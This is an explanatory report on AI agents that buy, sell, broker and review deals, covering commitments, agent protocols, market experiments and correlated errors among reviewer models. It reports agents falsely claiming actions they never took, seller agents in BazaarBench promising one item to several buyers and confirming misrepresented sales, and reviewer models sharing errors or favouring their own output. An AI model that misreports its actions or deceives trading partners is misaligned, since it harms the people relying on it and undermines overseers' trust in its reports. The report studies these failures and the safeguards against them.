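| Released | The firm gives up its claim | The supplier no longer has to deliver |
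| Assigned | The firm transfers its claim to a subsidiary | The supplier owes the laptops to the subsidiary |
| Violated | Friday ends after payment, without delivery or release | The firm has grounds for complaint |

If the firm never pays, the commitment lapses without being violated. Only the firm can release the supplier, since a debtor that could release itself would not be committed to anything. The table leaves out the seller agent's beliefs, so a supplier can violate its commitment in good faith, for example if its lorry breaks down. If the warehouse ships the laptops, there is no violation, even if the seller agent never meant to deliver them.

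The promise does not oblige the firm to pay. If the supplier delivered first by mistake, it would have discharged its own commitment and would need a second one, from the firm, to claim the money: C(firm, supplier, 20 laptops delivered, $18,000 paid). With only these two commitments in force, each side could wait for the other indefinitely without violating either, so one of them has to commit to going first.

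The parties may also disagree about which stage they have reached, because messages can cross in transit. Chopra and colleagues point out that a customer may then infer that the merchant is committed while the merchant infers that it isn't. This could happen if the merchant withdrew its promise just as the customer paid.

### What MCP and A2A record

Developers now connect agents mainly through two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP links an application built on a language model to outside data and tools, such as a database query. A2A links agents to one another. Each A2A agent has an "agent card" listing its abilities. An agent that receives a message can answer at once or open a task, which has its own identifier. The task may pause in a state such as "input-required" and ends in one such as "completed", "failed" or "rejected".

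Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, built the same system with MCP and with A2A. One agent turned a written description into a software model, two others checked the result, and a fourth coordinated them. The A2A version took 1,898 lines of code and six coordination steps per exchange, compared with 1,255 lines and two steps for MCP. But A2A kept track of conversations over several turns, which developers using MCP had to program themselves. Neither protocol had a built-in way to trace a whole collaboration across its subtasks.

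Predoaia and colleagues assessed the protocols against seven requirements, including discovery of other agents, streaming and access control. None concerned obligations, and none of the messages or task states described in their paper identifies a debtor, a creditor or a condition. Neither protocol, then, seems to record commitments by itself. A seller agent could mark its task "completed" once it had sent an order confirmation, while the supplier still owed all 20 laptops. If the task were marked "failed", the firm could not tell from that status whether it was due a refund.

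Either protocol can carry a commitment as structured data inside a message, much as signed payment mandates carry authority to pay. But the two firms would first have to agree on what the fields mean and who keeps the record.

### When agents contradict each other

Two agents may fill in the same fields differently. *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) presents a protocol language in which the designer ranks the agents' authority, called *sayso*, over each piece of information. In its purchase example, the buyer outranks the seller on the item, the seller outranks the buyer on the price, and only the buyer can give the delivery address.

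The buyer and seller agents may make conflicting statements about the same order at the same moment. If they disagree only about the item, the buyer's statement enters the shared record and the seller's has no effect. But if the buyer accepts "20 laptops with 16 GB of memory for $17,500" while the seller quotes "20 laptops with 8 GB for $18,000", they disagree about both the item and the price. The buyer has priority on the item and the seller on the price, so neither statement enters the record. The agents can resolve the conflict by settling one point at a time. The buyer first requests a quote for a particular model, and the seller then names a price.

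The ranking matters only when agents make statements at the same time. Under the example's rules, a buyer that acted first and alone could put its own price into its acceptance. A designer who wants only sellers to name prices should therefore give the buyer no say over the price.

Designers can also declare two acts incompatible, and Singh and colleagues give a procedure for checking in advance whether different agents could still perform both at once. Suppose a designer rules that a purchase can't end in both rejection and delivery, but forgets to stop a buyer from rejecting an offer it has already accepted. The check would show that the buyer could reject the order just as the shipper delivered it.

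In *Kiko*, a related system (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023), an agent's decision code fills in forms for the messages it may currently send, and a separate program called an adapter checks the completed forms together for contradictions. If the buyer fills in both "buy" and "reject" for one order, the adapter sends neither. A language model could presumably fill in the forms instead of hand-written code, and the adapter would still catch the contradiction. But it would not catch a consistent, well-formed promise that the supplier had no means of keeping.

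### Empty commitments

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied how often language models make empty commitments, which are promises to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing back control. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the program won't run again until the user writes. Whether a promise is empty depends only on the agent's set-up when it makes the promise, so a developer can detect the problem without waiting to see whether the agent follows through.

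A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the action, as when an agent without email offers to email a summary. It can also be empty because the agent may not be running when the action is due, or because the action depends on someone else and the agent has no way to pass on the request, as in "A colleague will call you back." Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In a *false action claim*, the agent reports an action it hasn't taken, such as setting a reminder. In an *unanchored* promise, the agent has a tool that could keep the promise but doesn't call it during that turn.

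They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a request to remember an allergy. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered each request in five set-ups. The table gives the share of answers with at least one of these failures when the model acted as a general assistant and its instructions did not mention what it could do between messages.

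| Set-up | Failures, four models combined |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, the failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, it declined or explained how users could get the result themselves.

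Models did not always use the tools they had. With a scheduler available, the four smaller models left 7.6% of the promises that needed it unanchored, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details. Tang and colleagues write that this problem remains in every model, but the evidence for that is weak. Gemma 4 12B left no promise unanchored in this set-up, and the confidence interval around GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of 1.2% includes zero.

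The agent's persona also mattered. Without tools, the four models failed less often as customer support staff for a fictional utility company (30.6% of answers) than as a general assistant. But 27.3% of the promises they made as support staff were empty because they relied on colleagues the agent couldn't reach, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. A seller agent also speaks for an organisation, so it may be prone to the same mistake.

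Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models what their software could do reduced failures without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to call the right tool or decline worked better without tools. With a scheduler, it reduced failures by only 4.4 percentage points and increased needless refusals by 8.8. The third remedy was to check each answer and have the model rewrite any that failed, which makes the answer honest but doesn't set the reminder. With a scheduler, this reduced failures by 12.5 points and increased needless refusals by only 0.8.

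These rates apply to requests chosen to invite promises. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the same method found 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, which is an overestimate because most of the ones people checked were not empty commitments. Just over half of the test requests came from hand-written templates, which produced more failures than the requests taken from real collections. The automatic checker also flagged too many replies as failures. The failure rate without tools is still at least 31.5% if every flagged failure that human annotators would have rejected is counted as a success and none that the checker missed are added.

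Tang and colleagues state other limits of the study. It used single exchanges in English, with simulated tools. It checked whether a model called a suitable tool but not whether the model entered the right date. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own answers, and it ran under different settings from the smaller models.

### Relying on a promise

The study tested promises to users, so its rates don't apply to agents that trade with one another, but promises between those agents can fail in the same way. Suppose the seller agent writes "Our warehouse will ship by Friday" but has no tool for sending orders to the warehouse. If the agent has the power to bind its supplier, the firm gets a valid claim to 20 laptops that nobody is preparing to ship. The promise may be fully binding even though it gives the firm no good reason to expect delivery. If the agent lacks that power, the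 firm may have neither the laptops nor a claim to them.

The buyer therefore has reason to check Singh's last claim, that the sender can make good on what it promises. Tang and colleagues do this by inspecting the agent's set-up, which the buyer can't see. An agent card can't confirm the claim either, because it only advertises abilities. A better safeguard is to hold back the $18,000 until the seller supplies a reservation number that the buyer can look up in the supplier's own order system. The entry should be for 20 laptops on Friday, because an agent can call the right tool with the wrong details. A message that reads "Your laptops are reserved" is not enough, because a false action claim would use the same words.

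Some promises need less checking than this. "This price is good until 5 p.m." requires no further action from the seller agent if the supplier's order system will honour the price. The agent can keep the promise "I'll let you know if the price drops" only if something runs it again, so a buyer that wants the lower price should arrange to ask for it.

Suppliers also have their own reasons to check their promises before sending them, while software can still rewrite an empty one. Once the firm has received the promise and paid, a correction is too late, because the supplier's commitment has become unconditional and only the firm can release the supplier from it.

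## Coordination among agents that buy, sell and broker

Even if all five agents in the laptop purchase kept every promise, the firm could still overpay or miss a better offer. The outcome depends on how the agents search, compare and bargain with one another. Since 2025, several research groups have put language models into market roles and recorded the resulting deals. Most of these markets were simulations, but in one, people handed over real goods at the end.

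### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built. An assistant agent represents each customer, and a service agent represents each business. Assistants can search for businesses, message them and pay. Service agents can reply and send order proposals. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 fictional businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

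The customer's payoff from an order is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. V, the value of a suitable order, is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If those items cost $11 on average, a suitable meal for $10 gives a payoff of 22 − 10 = 12. The same meal at a restaurant without live music gives −10. Adding up these payoffs gives consumer welfare.

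When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when the assistants had to write their own queries and page through the results, but the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right menu.

When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 1,800 to 600 units in Microsoft's summary). Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the assistant's context and bring in poor proposals early, which the assistant then accepts.

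### When the fastest offer wins

Assistants tended to accept early proposals. Across the models, they chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times in their mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

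These figures show a preference for speed, but they may not measure whether it harmed customers. A companion test of the order of search results used three identical businesses. If the proposals were identical too, accepting the first one did not harm the customer. The evidence that assistants sacrifice quality for speed is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from the fall in welfare when they had more businesses to choose from.

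In the laptop purchase, the harm would be easy to miss. Suppose one seller answers in two seconds with an offer of $19,500, and the other needs 40 seconds to check its stock before offering $18,000. If the buyer takes the first acceptable offer, the firm overpays by $1,500. The reviewer approves the order because it meets the specification and the budget. The slower supplier knows that it lost the sale but not why. Only the broker, which relays both offers, has both response times and both prices.

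The firm could require its buyer to wait until a set time, or the broker could hold all offers and release them together. Either rule would remove the reward for answering in two seconds. The reviewer could also ask to see the offers the buyer turned down.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models. The nearest recent evidence concerns the order in which options appear on a page. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks and repeated each task with the order reversed. Five models, all small and mostly old, picked the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, based their choices at least partly on the hotels themselves. But the models saw all the options at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether a newer model would wait for a second offer.

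### Unequal representation

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings, bargained and closed deals in the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, instead. In the one real market, which was all-Opus, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

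Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic warns that these estimates of the price gaps may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising partners.

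Participants showed little sign of noticing the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both parties. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance could easily produce that split, but with only 28 people, the survey could also have missed a modest preference.

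Asking an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. In this market, at least, the choice of model mattered more than the persona.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds large differences between developers as well. It measures how two agents divide the *surplus*, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Buyers got 53.5% on average, but their share ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% among Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Suppose the firm would pay up to $20,000 for the laptops and the supplier would accept as little as $16,000. A 52.7% share of the $4,000 surplus means a price of $17,892, and a 91.4% share means $16,344. Buyers did only slightly better when they made the opening proposal, getting 54.1% rather than 52.8%, a difference of $52 on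 the laptops.

The agents also failed to make full use of a strong position. In bargaining theory, the more patient party should get most of the surplus. When the buyer was far more patient than the seller, it should have got about 91%, but it got 70.9%. When the seller was more patient, the buyer should have got about 13%, but it got 40.2%. A firm in no hurry for its laptops might therefore lose part of its advantage by leaving the bargaining to an agent.

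Anthropic could see the inequality only because it sold the same goods several times. The buying firm sees one negotiation and one price. It could rehearse the purchase with different models in the buyer's role before choosing one, or compare its prices with what other firms paid. If it learned that the supplier uses a stronger model, it would know that it might be at a disadvantage, but not how large the disadvantage would be.

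A marketplace could instead restrict which agents both sides may use, though some users may lose from this. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives a constructed example in which two parties to a contract each choose a cheap or a costly model. The second party can also improve its bargaining position by adding a tool that looks up market prices. Each does best with the cheap model, and the second adds the tool, so both get a payoff of 3.90. With costly models and no tool they would get 3.91 and 4.23, but neither gains by switching alone. If the platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses slightly and would have reason to oppose the ban.

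### A shopkeeper and its manager

A firm with a weak agent might keep it and add a second agent to manage it. Anthropic tried this with a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius ran the shop alone. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for sensitive items, but it passed up profitable opportunities. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and the shop lost money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

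In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to put it under more pressure to perform. The manager set business goals and approved strategies. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but The Decoder also reports that the manager struggled to exercise its authority.

The shop became profitable in this phase. The manager's contribution is hard to separate from other changes, because Anthropic also replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better software. The fall in discounts is the result most closely tied to the manager's role. A rule in the payment software that rejected any sale below cost might have prevented the tungsten losses without a second agent.

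### Many buyers on one model

Stronger models don't all make the same trade-off between price and quality. Kireyev estimated how much each model would pay per night for one extra point of guest rating on a ten-point scale, at a typical price of $250. The estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071. Within a single product family, they were $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for its Mini version and $500 for its Nano version. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at $393. A firm that moves its buying agent to a cheaper version of the same model may therefore change what it buys, even if the instructions stay the same.

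Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' mistakes about what their principals want lead to poor purchases but leave market prices roughly right if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. When many firms use the same model, their agents share its biases, so the mistakes are not independent. If the agents all overvalue a brand, its price rises even though no principal cares about the brand, and other suppliers misjudge demand.

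Shortages can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 100 firms each want one lot of laptops, and two equally good suppliers have 60 lots each. If every buyer agent picks a supplier at random, each supplier will usually get between 40 and 60 orders, and every firm gets its laptops. If all 100 agents run on a model that breaks ties by choosing the first supplier on the list, 40 firms get nothing while the second supplier still has all 60 lots.

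None of the 100 firms would foresee this, since each agent made a reasonable choice. The first supplier would see a rush of orders, and a marketplace could see both the rush and the unsold stock. The marketplace could show the list in a different order to each buyer, or publish how many lots remain. Firms can help by stating more of their preferences, such as the warranty they need, so that fewer choices depend on the model's defaults. Sellers' agents that share a model could also act alike, including by raising prices at the same time.

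### Deals that fail after acceptance

A buyer whose offer is accepted may still not get the goods if the seller has also accepted someone else's offer for them. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated second-hand market where agents both buy and sell. Accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item, as on many real sites where people arrange sales by message. Three markets of 100 agents each ran for 30 simulated days. The researchers then made repeated copies of each market, put a different model in charge of 20 agents in each copy, and ran the copies for another week.

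All five models tested tried to promise one item to several buyers, even though their instructions asked for honest and careful trading. GPT-5.5, for instance, promised the same tablet to two people. The models made 71 such attempts under these instructions, and 107 when the instructions added sales targets and deadlines without asking anyone to break a rule. Part of this increase came from busier trading, as agreed deals also rose from 1,457 to 1,921.

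In a third set of runs, the 20 agents had instructions to exploit other traders. The table shows the share of their agreed sales that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had said.

| Model of the seller | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
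| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

A model that behaves only slightly worse when told to exploit people can still be unsafe, because it may already misbehave under ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4 mini listed goods it didn't own 22 times under each set of instructions.

Most of this did not show up in the market's own records, which counted a deal as complete once both agents had confirmed it. By that measure, agents under ordinary instructions completed 86% of deals. The rate dropped to 70% when Wang and colleagues assumed that any buyer who inspected an item before confirming would notice a problem and refuse the sale. The same assumption removed nearly all the profit from cheating. Instructions to exploit others raised average weekly earnings per agent from $20 to $33 without the assumption, but only from $17.65 to $18.18 with it. Real inspections would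 catch fewer problems, and buyers in the simulation could not inspect shipped goods before confirming.

If a seller agent accepts the firm's order and another firm's order for the same 20 laptops, its supplier owes 40. Neither buyer can tell, because each sees only its own conversation. The supplier can see both promises in its records, and so can a marketplace that handles both deals. Software can prevent the double sale by reserving the stock when the agent accepts the first order and rejecting the second acceptance. Making payment due only after inspection would also protect the firm when the supplier's records are wrong.

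### What a broker does

Brokers exist because buyers and sellers have trouble finding and trusting each other. They do several jobs, which one agent can combine. The first is matching buyers with sellers. A large market can do this with *deferred acceptance*, a procedure from 1962. Each buyer applies to its favourite seller. Each seller provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until no one is rejected. In the final matching, no buyer and seller both prefer each other to their own partners. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that few markets use the procedure because people find it tedious to rank every option. An agent that knows its principal's tastes could supply the ranking.

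A broker can also hold an auction. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses a market in which AI agents bid for a user's task. The winner pays its own bid, so bidders have a reason to bid less than the task is worth to them. If one agent values the task at $10 and bids $5, while another values it at $8 and bids $6, the second wins and $2 of value is lost. In simulations, the losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case.

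A broker filters offers by removing those that don't fit, which is useful when seeing more results leads buyers to make worse choices. Relaying offers needs no judgement if the broker passes on the exact text. Both jobs give the broker control over what the buyer knows.

Some brokers act for both the buyer, who wants a low price, and the seller, who wants a high one. Suppose the broker knows that the buyer would pay $20,000 and the seller would accept $16,000. A 2% commission would earn it $400 at the higher price and $320 at the lower, so it has an incentive to raise the price. A fixed fee removes this incentive, but the broker may still favour whichever side brings it more business. Neither side can check what the broker told the other. A marketplace could require separate agents for the buyer and the seller, and limit the broker to carrying messages between them.

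Many consumers will get an agent from the platform they shop on. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that bowling alleys hire out, and contrast them with agents that users bring with them. A platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may favour the platform's own products. LaMontagne points out in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that it may also never mention a rival's better offer.

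### A shortlist paid for by sellers

A broker can steer a buyer without telling it anything false. Suppose four suppliers offer laptops to a firm, the broker may send the firm a shortlist of two, and the successful supplier pays the broker a commission. Every offer meets the specification and the budget, but the laptops differ in quality, so they are worth different amounts to the firm.

| Supplier | Price | Worth to the firm | Firm's gain | Broker's commission |
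|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $17,500 | $21,500 | $4,000 | $200 |
| B | $18,000 | $21,000 | $3,000 | $300 |
| C | $18,500 | $20,500 | $2,000 | $700 |
| D | $19,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $900 |

The buyer agent always picks the offer with the larger gain. It picks A from any shortlist that includes A, and the broker earns $200. It picks B over C or D, and the broker earns $300. It picks C only when the other offer is D, and the broker earns $700, so a broker that wants the highest commission sends C and D. D's commission is even higher, but the buyer would never choose D, and the broker includes it only so that the buyer picks C.

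The firm is $2,000 worse off than if it had chosen A, while the broker gains $500. A smarter buyer agent wouldn't help, because this one already makes the best choice from the offers it sees. The reviewer would approve C because it is cheaper and better than the only alternative in the file. Suppliers A and B know what they offered but don't know that the firm never saw their offers.

Paying the broker to find a good deal can be expensive. If the firm added a share s of its gain to the commission, the broker would prefer A to C only if

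200 + 4,000s > 700 + 2,000s,

which means a share above 25%, or more than $1,000. Disclosing the commissions would show the firm that the broker has a reason to prefer C, but not that it left out A. The duty in the original example, to pass on every offer complete and unaltered, works better if the firm can check it. Suppliers could file a copy of each offer in a register that the reviewer can read.

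With some buyers, the broker could get C chosen without leaving out any offers. If it sent all four with C at the top, the five models in Kireyev's study that follow list order would nearly always choose C. For the other models, a seller could study what affects their choices. With some of them, price has little effect until it passes about $200 a night, after which they are much less likely to choose the offer, so a hotel could charge just below that point.

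Experiments with better-informed sellers suggest that buyer agents overlook such incentives. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used GPT-5.1 on both sides of a market for *credence goods*, such as car repairs, where the customer can't tell even afterwards whether the work was necessary. An expert that earns $50 on a major repair and $10 on a minor one has a reason to recommend the major one, so a careful customer would look at the expert's profit on each. The buyer agents looked mostly at prices, and over repeated rounds the experts got away with widespread fraud. Giving the experts a concern for others made them more honest but didn't improve the prices they set. These experts sold their own services, so the result applies to brokers only by analogy.

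Steering can also benefit buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which an AI adviser biases its recommendations to lower a monopolist's price. If the broker refused to recommend any offer above $18,000, supplier C might cut its price rather than lose the sale. Whether steering helps or harms the buyer depends on who pays the broker and who can check its list.

### Cheaper deals and crowded markets

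Economists expect agents to cut *transaction costs*, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure the other side delivers. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help explain why firms exist, since it is often cheaper to employ someone than to negotiate each task separately. Shahidi and colleagues list the likely savings. An agent can ask for many quotes at once, bargain for months without losing patience, and take on searches a person would find too much trouble. Buyers would also be less likely to misjudge their phone use and choose a bad contract as a result.

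Part of this forecast assumes that an agent will consider every option, whereas a person would look at only a sample. The assistants in Magentic Marketplace also mostly looked at a sample, and they made worse choices when they had more options. Newer models may do better. Another reason for caution is that many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, because it made them so easy to compare, and that largely didn't happen.

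When messages are cheap to send, recipients bear the cost of reading more of them. Suppose a firm is buying laptops, and asking a supplier for a quote costs it $20 in staff time, so it asks three. Each supplier spends $2 answering, so the search costs the firm $60 and the suppliers $6 in total. With an agent, each request costs the firm 10 cents, and it asks 50 suppliers. The firm now spends only $5, but the suppliers spend $100, so the total rises from $66 to $105. The wider search is worthwhile overall only if it finds laptops worth at least $39 more to the firm. A lower price alone doesn't count towards this, because it only moves money from the supplier to the firm.

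The firm sees what it saves, but only the suppliers see the burden of handling its requests. Shahidi and colleagues expect the same problem in hiring, where applicants can send hundreds of tailored letters, making it harder for employers to pick out the right person. They suggest charging senders for this burden. With a charge of $2 per request, the firm would ask another supplier only if it expected to gain more than $2.10 from the answer. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page they fetch.

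Platforms can also limit crowding by blocking outside agents. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, which had complained of access without permission. Such a block reduces unwanted traffic, but it also keeps out agents that could compare the platform's offers with its rivals'.

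## Agents that review other agents' work

In most of these market experiments, a deal took effect as soon as two agents agreed on it. In the laptop purchase, a third agent has to approve the deal first. Because the buyer and the reviewer are separate agents, neither can commit the firm to a large order alone. The review also gives the firm a second chance to catch a mistake, such as laptops with 8 GB of memory when the firm specified 16. Others can rely on the reviewer's decision, so the supplier can ship and the finance department can pay without repeating the check.

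The reviewer can do this only if it doesn't repeat the buyer's mistakes. It needs the specification, the budget and the sellers' original offers, because a summary written by the buyer may contain the error it is supposed to find. It must also be competent enough to notice the error, and its refusal must stop the order. The firm can use its rules and software to give the reviewer the evidence and the power to refuse. Independence and competence are harder to establish, because an approval looks the same with or without them.

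### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the buyer gets 10% of its orders wrong, and the reviewer misjudges 10% of the orders it checks. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of orders. More generally, if p is the error rate of each agent and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

P(both err) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both agents err on the same orders. With ρ = 0.5, both err on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of orders. The reviewer then misses 55% of the buyer's bad orders instead of 10%, although its own error rate hasn't changed.

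The table shows what happens to 1,000 orders, 100 of them bad.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders approved | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Good orders refused | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Share of approved orders that are bad | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the reviewer refuses fewer good orders, which causes staff less trouble, but it also lets more mistakes through. At a correlation of 1 it approves everything, so the firm would get the same result from a program that approved every order without reading it.

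### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

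The 60% is not a value for ρ. It measures how often two wrong answers match, while ρ depends on how often both models are wrong about the same question. Later studies estimated ρ itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of k judges with this correlation carries as much information as

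k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product data for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

The correlation seems to be at least as high among the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across all the frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. The correlation of 0.5 in the laptop example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

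Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models, at only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. Suppose the buyer errs on 8% of orders. If the reviewer is a second frontier model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56, about 4.8% of all orders would be bad and still get approved. A small model as reviewer would reduce this to about 3.6%, but it would also wrongly refuse about 30% of all orders, compared with 3% for the frontier model. These rates come from a multiple-choice test, so the balance could be different for real purchasing errors.

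Adding reviewers and taking a vote doesn't remove shared errors. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. People also share errors, though perhaps less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

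### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the buyer might also favour the buyer's work because it resembles the reviewer's own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, models could recognise their own output and rated it more highly, and models that were better at recognising it showed more bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned how much of this was self-preference. A model that answers a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so may choose its own by guesswork. They therefore measured how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

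About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after the correction. In one test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own inferior answers 35.3% of the time, but this was only 6.5 percentage points more than it preferred other models' inferior answers. In a different test, Gemma 2 9B preferred its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, which was 22.9 points more than it preferred those of other models. Qwen 2.5 7B favoured other models' inferior answers in one test and its own in another.

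These judges are mostly small or old, so the size of the bias in current models is uncertain. Shared errors are probably the greater risk for the firm. Self-preference should disappear if the reviewer runs on an unrelated model, but most of the correlation between errors may remain.

### Code, documents and blocked actions

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors in total. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently produced all 30. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session without the original conversation, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

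The improvement could have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than one by the original model. Starting a new session also made no significant difference on its own.

For the same-model reviews, Song also had only transcribed results, with no raw output, and excluded one run because its origin was doubtful. The study is best treated as a suggestion that mixed pairs are worth trying, though even the best pair missed more than four in ten errors.

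*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested a checker that could block an agent's actions before they took effect. Replacing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker did not reduce serious errors. Their rate was 2.1 points higher, with a confidence interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 higher, and the new checker blocked about half as many actions. When the agent ran on Gemma, the replacement also meant that the agent and checker were no longer the same model. In that case the rate fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 5.9. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from using different models for the agent and the checker.

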